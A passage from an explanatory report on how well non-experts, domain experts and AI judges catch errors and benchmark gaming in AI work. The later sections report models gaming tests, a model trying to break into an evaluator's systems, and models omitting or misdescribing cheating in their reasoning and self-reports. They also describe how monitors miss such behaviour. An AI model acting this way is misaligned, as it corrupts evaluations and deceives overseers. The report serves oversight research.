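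The hidden text made these experiments convenient, but it also made the judge's job easier than real expert review, because a reader who understands a quotation from a story may not understand one from a physics derivation.

Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of disputed factual claims. Carro and colleagues tested more specialist topics, recruiting 507 people online for five experiments about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person first chose between a true and a false statement. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, in three rounds of up to 100 words each, and the person chose again. By design, about half of each group started with a mistaken general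 belief about the topic.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then a group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant for single judges and for both kinds of vote, but not for the discussion groups. Those groups had already reached 63.0% before they started talking, so the discussion added nothing. The votes reused judgments from the other conditions.

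These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The single judges started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Flipping a coin would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points, more than half of the 16-point gain they made with debate. The group with one adviser started at 51.3%, so guessing would not have improved its accuracy. The published percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the reason the debate group finished nine points higher.

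Judges were correct more often when they were confident. In the pooled data from the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. A reviewer could use debate to settle the cases where they are confident and send the rest to an expert, but a quarter of the confident judgments in these experiments were wrong.

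### When the assistant is wrong

An adviser that is wrong half the time does not represent current AI systems well. Someone who always followed its advice would score 50%, about the same as the people in Carro's experiment. Real assistants are right much more often, so it is sensible to trust them and harder to notice their errors.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with an assistant that was right 75% of the time. They told participants that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban.

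In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to an early GPT model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answer every time.

Each person received one question on which the model's own answer was wrong, and in 72 of these 192 cases (37.5%) the person ended up with the right answer. The overall accuracy implies that people also did not choose the model's answer in about 18% of the cases where it was right. The 37.5% overstates how well people caught the model's errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In only 40 did people find the right answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing together information from different questions. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a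 model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

Whether a reviewer improves on simply trusting the model depends on three numbers. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *h* the reviewer's hit rate on its errors and *f* the false alarm rate. On questions with two answers, where rejecting one means choosing the other,

reviewer's accuracy = *m*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *m*)*h*.

This exceeds *m* only if (1 − *m*)*h* > *mf*, or

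*h* / *f* > *m* / (1 − *m*).

To do better than accepting every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time, a reviewer must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The people in the first study were about twice as likely. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19, and a reviewer who rejects 18% of right answers could not reach it even by catching every error. A reviewer who accepts every answer from that model scores 95% without catching any errors, so high overall accuracy with AI help is not evidence that reviewers are checking the answers.

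Half of the participants in the first study also read short arguments by the model for both answers before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit. They did better than the others on questions where the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, though the result is consistent with the idea behind debate.

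The second study removed several possible reasons for poor performance. Its 106 freelancers were chosen for their reliability, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to check its answer. For example, when the task was to translate "I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the list included a suggestion to look up the two candidate verbs.

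The lists did not help. People scored 73% with them and 74% without them, again slightly below the model. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. After doing their own research, people were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The pattern also held for the last 39 participants, who were offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people may have treated any confirmed detail as support for the conclusion. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and looking them up feels like checking the answer itself.

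Ten other people answered the same questions using web search, without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, and two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answer. With only ten people, those two scores may reflect luck or unusual talent. Another possible explanation is that reading the model's answer first pulls everyone's accuracy towards the model's, including that of people who could have done better.

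An earlier study, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, reached a more hopeful conclusion. It found that people working with a model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suspect that much of the benefit came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy works when people and models know different things, but a reviewer with no knowledge of the field could only trust the model.

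## What do domain experts catch, and what do they miss?

Experts catch many wrong results that a non-expert would accept, but which ones they catch depends on their expertise. A mathematician may spot a false step at once but not realize that the model copied the rest of the proof. Four kinds of knowledge help in checking a benchmark result, and few reviewers have them all.

| Knowledge of | What it exposes | What it can miss |
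|---|---|---|
| The subject | False steps, invented facts, impossible results | A correct answer that the model copied |
| The task and its grader | Outputs that satisfy the grader but not the designers' intent | Mistakes in the subject itself |
| The habits of AI models | Invented references, vagueness at the hardest step, empty claims of checking | Errors that don't fit the usual pattern |
| Statistics and forensics | Implausible scores, leaked data, copying recorded in the transcript | Ordinary mistakes in reasoning |

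Exposing some tricks takes knowledge of both the domain and the grader. A chip specialist would know that o3's routine was impossibly fast, but would need to know how METR's grader worked to see where the answer came from. Statistics alone can raise suspicion, as with Poolside's implausible score.

### Maintainers and patches that passed the tests

The most detailed measurement of what experts add to an automatic grader comes from software. In March 2026, METR published a study of patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which together account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

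The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: three older Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. They could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

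Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR mixed in 47 patches by humans that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the rejections were probably about details. METR then scaled the results so that human patches would score 100%:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of patches accepted / 0.68.

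A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The automatic scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. After adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, adjusted |
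|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure is based on only 47 human patches, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, which is still large.

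The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Let *s* be the share of test-passing AI patches that are good enough to accept, and *c* the share of the others that maintainers accept by mistake. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, so if they treat good AI patches like good human ones,

0.39 = 0.68*s* + *c*(1 − *s*).

METR's adjustment implies that maintainers never approved a bad patch (*c* = 0), in which case 57% of the test-passing patches were good enough. If maintainers mistakenly approved 10% of the bad ones, the figure falls to 50%. METR did not plant any bad patches, so nobody knows the maintainers' actual rate of wrong approvals.

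METR sorted the rejections by main reason: the patch did not fix the bug, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models. A clumsy patch that fixes the bug has still done the task, so poor style is not gaming. Even a patch that fails to fix the bug may be an honest attempt that the tests were too weak to reject. The 24-point gap therefore measures how much the test results overstate the share of usable patches, not how often models cheat.

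METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap may be different for current models. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could come from the project or from a strict reviewer.

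In a smaller study in August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two other projects. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged that none was ready to use, including the four that had passed. One of those four did not do what the task required, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that the test-passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, on tasks that had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours.

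The rise from no acceptable patches in 2025 to 39% of the test-passing ones in 2026 does not measure progress, because the earlier study counted missing tests as a failure and had no human patches for comparison. Its tasks were also much larger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

In several runs in the 2025 study, the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. A maintainer reading only the patch could miss this. METR discovered it when checking the runs for cheating, and excluded those runs.

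### How specialists graded AI proofs

A mathematical proof can be wrong even if its conclusion is right, so specialists have to read the argument. *First Proof* (2026) began in February with ten questions that mathematicians had answered in their own research but not yet published. Anyone could try them with any AI system, and the organisers did not grade the results.

The organisers ran and graded the next round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe. Four AI systems attempted ten new problems and produced 39 submissions; a technical failure cost one system its fortieth. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, refereed the submissions under random animal names. At least two of them reported on each submission, and the editors then settled on a verdict. The published verdicts add up as follows:

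| Verdict | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

The 17 submissions in the top two rows count as solutions. Some of the rejected submissions included an admission that they were incomplete, but others looked finished.

One system answered a geometry problem by proving a different, weaker theorem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem relied on a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The answer attributed this theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed. A non-specialist could also have looked up the paper, but would have had trouble telling whether it stated the theorem in other words.

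In a less obvious error, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result about random processes as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with possible exceptions on a set of measure zero. The submission called the stronger version its key point, so the wrong citation hid the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues note that this error would be hard for a non-expert to isolate.

Specialists can also become suspicious before they find an error. One proof about probabilities cited a lemma as a known result. The referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker version would imply a form of an unproved conjecture, so the lemma was very unlikely to be a standard result. The cited papers did not contain the lemma.

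The referees' reports also describe habits of the AI systems that a reviewer can learn to spot without knowing the mathematics. The systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail but say little about the hardest one, sometimes only that it followed from "standard arguments". The referees found missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 submissions. A non-expert could use these signs to decide where to ask for help, but not to reject a proof, because several correct proofs also had serious citation problems.

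Two of the correct proofs closely followed a paper by the geometer Richard Schwartz without citing it, and used the same letters as labels. Schwartz had set the problem as a variation on his own published result. An expert in the field who didn't know that paper might have credited the systems with an original idea.

The referees sometimes disagreed. They debated whether one proof deserved rejection or major revisions, and spent a lot of time trying to fill its gap themselves. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which uses the referees' reports to test automatic checkers, left out one error-prone system and then kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, leaving fewer than 20 of about 30. The disagreements may not have been about correctness, since one referee might ask for minor revisions where another asked for none. Like METR's maintainers, the referees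 were never tested on planted errors, so nobody knows how often they approve incorrect proofs.

The third round, in October 2026, also accounted for the time referees lose to bad proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a wrong proof could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank page or an openly incomplete answer received zero. For example, if a correct proof earned one point and a wrong one lost half a point, a system would gain on average by submitting only if its chance of being right were above one third.

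### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can pass an expert's line-by-line check and still not solve the problem. This happened often when Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe how they graded the answers.

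Aletheia's own checking step reduced the 700 answers to 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians then went through these quickly. Most of them were not specialists in the relevant areas, and the team accepted that their judgments might be less reliable. Specialists examined the most promising answers and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a result was new. Leaving out 12 ambiguous cases, the final grades were:

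| Grade | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Valid and answers the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

A grader that checked only the logic would have passed 63 answers, nearly five times the number that answered the question. Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, can mean two different ways of combining sequences. The website explains which meanings it uses, but Aletheia had not received those explanations. The misreadings often made the proof trivial, though nothing suggests that the model was looking for an easier question. Checking the proofs by machine would not have caught the misreadings, because a valid proof of the wrong statement still passes.

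Sometimes the website listed a different question from the one intended. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly proved the statement as listed, which the site had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, although he had stated it correctly in two others. To catch this, a reviewer had to know the history of the problem as well as the subject.

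Feng and colleagues spent longer on these questions of meaning and novelty than on checking the proofs. Of the 13 problems that were solved as intended, eight already had solutions in the literature. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but further searches reduced that to five. One of the other problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese competition. Another was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

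When Aletheia appeared to have rediscovered an answer, the team searched its reasoning logs for signs that it had copied a published proof. They found none, but the logs don't record what the model absorbed in training. A specialist can therefore confirm that a proof is right without knowing whether the model worked it out.

These proportions no longer reflect what AI can do in mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that by August 2026 OpenAI had released its Astra model's solutions to ten open problems, all with machine-checkable proofs. Reviewers still have to confirm that such a proof answers the intended question.

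### The physics paper built on GPT-5's idea

The referees and mathematicians in these two projects knew they were grading AI work and expected errors. Ordinary peer reviewers are less suspicious. In late 2025, *Physics Letters B* published a paper by Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University. The paper's main idea had come from GPT-5, and other physicists soon disputed its central claim.

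Standard quantum theory is linear, meaning that the rule for how a system changes doesn't depend on the system's state. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), Hsu asked whether a nonlinear theory, in which the rule does depend on the state, could be consistent with relativity.

Hsu writes that *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* began when he was testing GPT-5 on his 2014 paper about nonlinear theories. The model proposed approaching the question through an older formulation of quantum theory by Tomonaga and Schwinger. Hsu then used some copies of AI models to produce each step and others to check it.

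The Tomonaga–Schwinger formulation divides spacetime into slices, each representing one moment, and moves a slice forward a little at a time. Relativity requires that the order of two small moves make no difference if they happen at points *x* and *y* that are too far apart for light to connect them. In symbols,

[δ/δσ(*x*), δ/δσ(*y*)] |Ψ⟩ = 0,

where |Ψ⟩ is the state of the system, δ/δσ(*x*) is the effect of moving the slice at *x*, and the square brackets stand for the difference between the two orders. Hsu worked out what this condition requires of a nonlinear theory and concluded that such theories violate it.

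Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first criticized the paper only as unnecessary. Physicists had known for 35 years that nonlinear theories conflict with relativity, he wrote in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), posted under the name superposer. He had no reason to think the paper was wrong until he looked more closely, and he then added an update saying that it was.

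His technical reply, *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025), applies the condition to ordinary linear theories as well as nonlinear ones. It also separates local theories, in which the rule at each point involves only that point, from nonlocal ones:

| | Local | Nonlocal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear | Passes | Fails |

Whether a theory passes depends only on whether it is local, so the condition does not test for nonlinearity. According to Oppenheim, the local nonlinear theory should fail. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown that in such a theory, measuring one of two entangled particles would instantly change the rule governing the other, however far away.

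Hsu's paper does say that the local nonlinear theory passes only under an extra assumption, called microcausality, that the order of operations at distant points makes no difference. It argues that nonlinear theories do not preserve this property, so the theory fails after all. The dispute is mainly about this step, which Oppenheim calls unwarranted. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, describes the paper more favourably in *AI's First Physics Paper*, but also thinks the argument shows only that microcausality might fail.

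In February 2026, Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Center for Physics in Budapest rederived the result in a more standard formulation. In *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (Diósi, 2026), he finds that the condition holds for the local nonlinear theory and that Hsu's central claim is therefore incorrect. Diósi and Oppenheim reject the same step in Hsu's argument but disagree about what follows. Oppenheim says the theory violates relativity in a way that the condition can't detect. Diósi thinks its equation remains consistent with relativity, even though measurements would break the normal order of cause and effect.

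In a comment under Oppenheim's post, Hsu pointed out that a recent nonlinear model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, which they believe escapes the older objections, fails the new condition. He suggested that the condition may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks, and argued that the question deserves a closer look because researchers still propose nonlinear theories.

This is a better answer to the charge that the paper was unnecessary than to the charge that it was wrong. The Kaplan–Rajendran model is nonlocal, so Oppenheim's table also predicts that it will fail. Kajuri still considers this the paper's most valuable result, because the nonlocality is hidden in how the model depends on the state, and he knew of no published refutation. He also found a possible problem with the whole approach. An older paper by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that the Tomonaga–Schwinger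 formulation generally breaks down in more than two dimensions, and GPT-5 had not connected that paper with the question. Hsu replied that this result concerns moves between distant slices, not the small moves that his condition tests.

The paper's central claim is probably wrong, though its condition may still help to rule out some theories. Diósi's rederivation is strong evidence because it reaches the disputed step by another route. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit calls the paper nonsense in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, but he is passing on Oppenheim's conclusion, so his endorsement adds little by Goldman's test of independence.

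The paper passed peer review even though at least one referee engaged with the physics. The episode notes for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, on Hsu's own podcast Manifold, describe the Kaplan–Rajendran model as a test case prompted by a referee. Oppenheim reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also missed the flaw until he pointed them to it. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that Hsu himself had warned that even experts can miss a model's mistakes.

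### Why credentials are not enough

Oppenheim first thought the paper was merely unnecessary and later concluded that it was wrong. His credentials hadn't changed, but he had examined the paper more closely and tested its argument himself. Matthew Schwartz also found the problem in Claude's central formula through his own testing, and he needed hours to confirm the error.

Reviewers who know the exact problem can check a result faster, but they still have to do the checking. When OpenAI announced a physics result by GPT-5.2, the physicist Jakub Krys realised that he had spent four years of his PhD on the same topic. He recalls in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that he already knew more than half of the papers cited in the work, but still reopened his thesis and spent "many, many hours" on the details before he felt able to judge it.

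Familiarity with a subject can also mislead experts. Hsu supported the disputed step partly with his earlier work, which showed that a nonlinear theory could instantly link distant particles. Diósi objects that the earlier theory was nonlocal from the start, so its result doesn't carry over to the local theory in the new paper. Someone new to the subject would not have relied on the earlier result, because they would not have known about it.

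None of these studies varied time, familiarity and credentials separately, so their relative importance is a judgment based on a handful of cases. In those cases, credentials mostly determined who could check the work, but finding the error depended on having time and deriving the result independently. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, which shows that even people who know a project well can disagree about what is acceptable.

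When an expert vouches for a benchmark result, a non-expert should ask what the expert did. "A physics professor reviewed the answer" could mean that the professor spent ten minutes reading a well-written summary. The endorsement is much more informative if the professor rederived the central formula by a different method, compared the answer with the exact wording of the task, and had access to the transcript and the grader's code.

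## Can AI judges find gaming by reading what the model did?

AI judges find most gaming when the trick is familiar and the code or transcript is short. They miss more in long transcripts of agents using tools, and they sometimes describe an unfamiliar trick accurately without flagging it. If the model's actions look normal and the error is in the mathematics or science, a judge has to understand the subject to catch it, and weak judges accept almost everything.

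### From thousands of runs to a few suspicious ones

METR's 2025 post on reward hacking says that its staff first read the RE-Bench runs with unusually high scores. In the three groups of tasks where this turned up gaming, they then read every run and found far more, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't raised the score.

High scores don't help detect gaming on HCAST, because many of its tasks are pass or fail and a gamed pass looks like any other. METR instead gave the model's outputs to an AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked it to point to any cheating and estimate how likely it was to be intentional. Both the judge and the check for high scores raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose runs for people to review.

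METR compared the two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found five gamed runs between them:

| | Judge flagged the run | Judge missed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually high score | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary score | 2 | Unknown |

The empty cell can be estimated in the way that ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If the two methods miss runs independently,

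estimated total = (found by judge × found by score) / found by both = 4 × 3 / 2 = 6.

That suggests both methods missed one gamed run. With such small counts, the true number could easily be zero or several. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because blatant tricks are easier for both methods to find and subtle ones are more likely to escape both. METR concluded that it might have significantly underestimated the amount of gaming, though it called its judge crude and thought a much more accurate one was feasible.

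The last step is manual review, which METR feared it might stop trusting as models improve. Some cases are already ambiguous. On one programming task, the agent often assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, although there were none to read. METR counted this as gaming but said it was unclear whether the agent was really cheating.

Such decisions can greatly change a result. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

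CAISI recommends starting with judges that flag too much, such as any use of internet search, and narrowing the rules after people review the flags. It also used disagreements between judges to find unclear rules. Its judges sometimes mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts, and giving them the intended solution made them much more reliable. A reviewer without domain expertise can therefore run a judge, but the judge works best with a solution written by an expert.

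### A judge against held-out tests and file checks

Held-out tests and checks for altered files cost less to run than an AI judge. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, compared all three with human review. It gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder with the test program and most of the test cases, which it could read or edit. The benchmark held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem.

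The judges read the problem and the final program, but not the transcript. People then reviewed the submissions that any of the checks had flagged, which covered 27 problems. The results below are for three commercial products, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but the judges' figures leave out Gemini CLI.

| Check | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Three programs that relied on a pattern in the test data | 4 of the 14 programs that passed only the visible tests were honest attempts |
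| Changes to the test files | Answers written into the program itself | Every flagged submission contained a correct program |
| GPT-5 as judge | 2 of 12 gamed programs | 3 of 296 other programs |

The file check did badly because Gemini CLI was the only product that touched the test files, and it usually deleted the test program after passing, apparently to tidy up. Both programs that GPT-5 missed answered a problem with a faulty test case. The judge couldn't see the tests, so code written to satisfy the faulty one may have looked like an ordinary mistake.

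GPT-5 may have missed more than those two gamed programs, because the researchers spot-checked only some of the submissions that no check had flagged and assumed the rest were honest. If four more gamed programs had escaped every check, GPT-5 would have caught 10 of 16 (63%) instead of 10 of 12 (83%). Even with no hidden cases, catching 10 of 12 is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

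Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many gamed programs passed both the held-out tests and the judge. That is plausible for short programs with precise requirements. They warn that gaming is probably harder to detect in larger projects, noting that judges in ImpossibleBench did substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks than on LiveCodeBench problems. They also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which a judge missed 16.7% of gamed runs, the same share as in EvilGenie, but had a false alarm rate of 4.6%, compared with 1% in EvilGenie.

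### Which tricks judges recognise

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It combined eleven public datasets of gamed and clean responses and tested six inexpensive models as judges on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. Each judge read a task and a response and estimated the probability of gaming. With a cut-off of 50%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 93.4% of the examples correctly and flagged 2.2% of clean responses as gamed. GPT-5 Nano classified 75.3% correctly and flagged 35.3% of clean responses.

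Accuracy varied with the kind of gaming:

| Kind of gaming | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the code that awards the score | 99.7% | 57.8% |
| Padding the style to please the grader | 94.7% | 66.2% |
| Hiding how the model got its result | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Passing a check without a real solution | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| Interfering with the test environment | 67.4% | 79.1% |

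The last row is based on at most 43 examples. The other rows show that one judge can be nearly perfect on a trick that another often gets wrong, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge's overall accuracy applies to a particular benchmark.

Two of the datasets consist of long transcripts in which agents use tools, as they do on current benchmarks. The four strongest judges tested on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four, and their hit rates were 25 to 28 points lower. Length may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ in their tasks and in how people labelled them. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, which may be harder still. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) cites a study in which judges missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens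 of harmless activity.

RH-Detect contains roughly equal numbers of gamed and clean examples. If models instead gamed only 2% of runs, a judge that caught every case and wrongly flagged just 2.2% of clean runs would still be wrong in about half of its flags. None of the six judges was among the strongest models available, and a stronger one might do better.

Kezendirane's own small experiment, from November 2026, concerns a trick the judge has not been told about. An agent has to match a list of orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of listed orders it has marked complete. The agent can inflate this score by adding orders nobody asked for. If it has finished two of four required orders, its score is 50%. If it then adds and finishes two easy ones, the score rises to 4/6, or 67%, with no progress on the task.

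Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught all ten scripted examples of two tricks that its prompt described. It flagged none of 30 scripted runs in which the agent padded the list with extra orders. It usually described those orders correctly but treated the run as unfinished work. This happened even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raised the visible score without real progress.

A much smaller Llama model, given the full record and a different prompt, flagged all 25 padded runs in the second batch and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. But its explanations described actions that had never happened, so a person who checked them against the transcript might have dismissed a correct flag.

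This was one artificial task with small models. A program with two rules caught all 14 attempts at the two known tricks in Kezendirane's main sample, while Gemini caught 9 with the main prompt. A judge is most useful for tricks that nobody has written a rule for, such as the padded list.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

An evaluator could also ask the model whether it cheated, or look for intent to cheat in its chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined both methods in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). Models had to find a hidden flag by hacking into a simulated system, within rules about what they could attack. AISI counted any out-of-scope or rule-breaking action as cheating, whether or not it worked, and did not prompt any model to cheat.

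An AI judge read the full record of each run. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much it missed. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the number of runs as 475 for each model, and The Decoder lists the same rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
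|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance alone could move each rate by two or three percentage points, so the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of models with similar rates means little. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds and found no clear link between cheating and capability.

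Asking the models about their cheating worked poorly. They did not consistently admit to it, and called it wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they described exactly what they had done but presented it as allowed. AISI thinks some of these cases may have been genuine misunderstandings. Either way, an honest description only helps a reviewer who knows the rules well enough to see that the action broke them.

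The chain of thought also showed no sign of cheating in many cases. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write before each action, and The Decoder reports that it wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cheating cases. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. These percentages cover only cheating that the judge detected, so they don't measure how well the chain of thought would reveal cheating that the judge missed.

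A year earlier, reasoning had looked more promising. METR built a classifier for signs of reward hacking in reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR then read the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random others, and confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about gaming and closely matched what o3 had written in its outputs. But METR had selected these cases by their reasoning, so the pilot could not measure how often o3 gamed a task without mentioning it.

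RH-Detect also suggests that a model's reasoning alone is a poor substitute for the full transcript. Quan and colleagues used 800 examples to measure how often Qwen 3.5 Flash rated a random gamed example as more suspicious than a random clean one. It did so 97.7% of the time with the full transcript, 95.0% with the reasoning removed, and 64.5% with only the reasoning. Guessing would give 50%.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which penalising flagged reasoning during training led models to hide it.

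For its published capability results, AISI also manually reviews the transcripts to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. This matters because the rates in the table count attempts, and most readers of a score want to know about successes. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports. It can't rule out cheating that its reviewers failed to recognise, and it warns that reviewing takes time that evaluators may not have when developers release models quickly.

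In the most serious case, a security alert raised the alarm, rather than a reading of what the model did. AISI had set up one task wrongly, so no model could solve it. One model triggered the alert when it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

### When the mistake is in the mathematics

A model can produce a worthless result without doing anything that looks suspicious in the transcript. In Matthew Schwartz's project, Claude copied a formula from the wrong physical system without breaking any rules or tampering with a grader. A judge has to follow the argument to catch an error like that.

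*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) measured how well models check the steps of mathematical solutions. It used 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps, using the official solutions as references. A step counted as correct only if it was properly justified and didn't depend on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong.

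The researchers then had 29 models mark the same steps. Their published averages imply these rates:

| Judge | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% |

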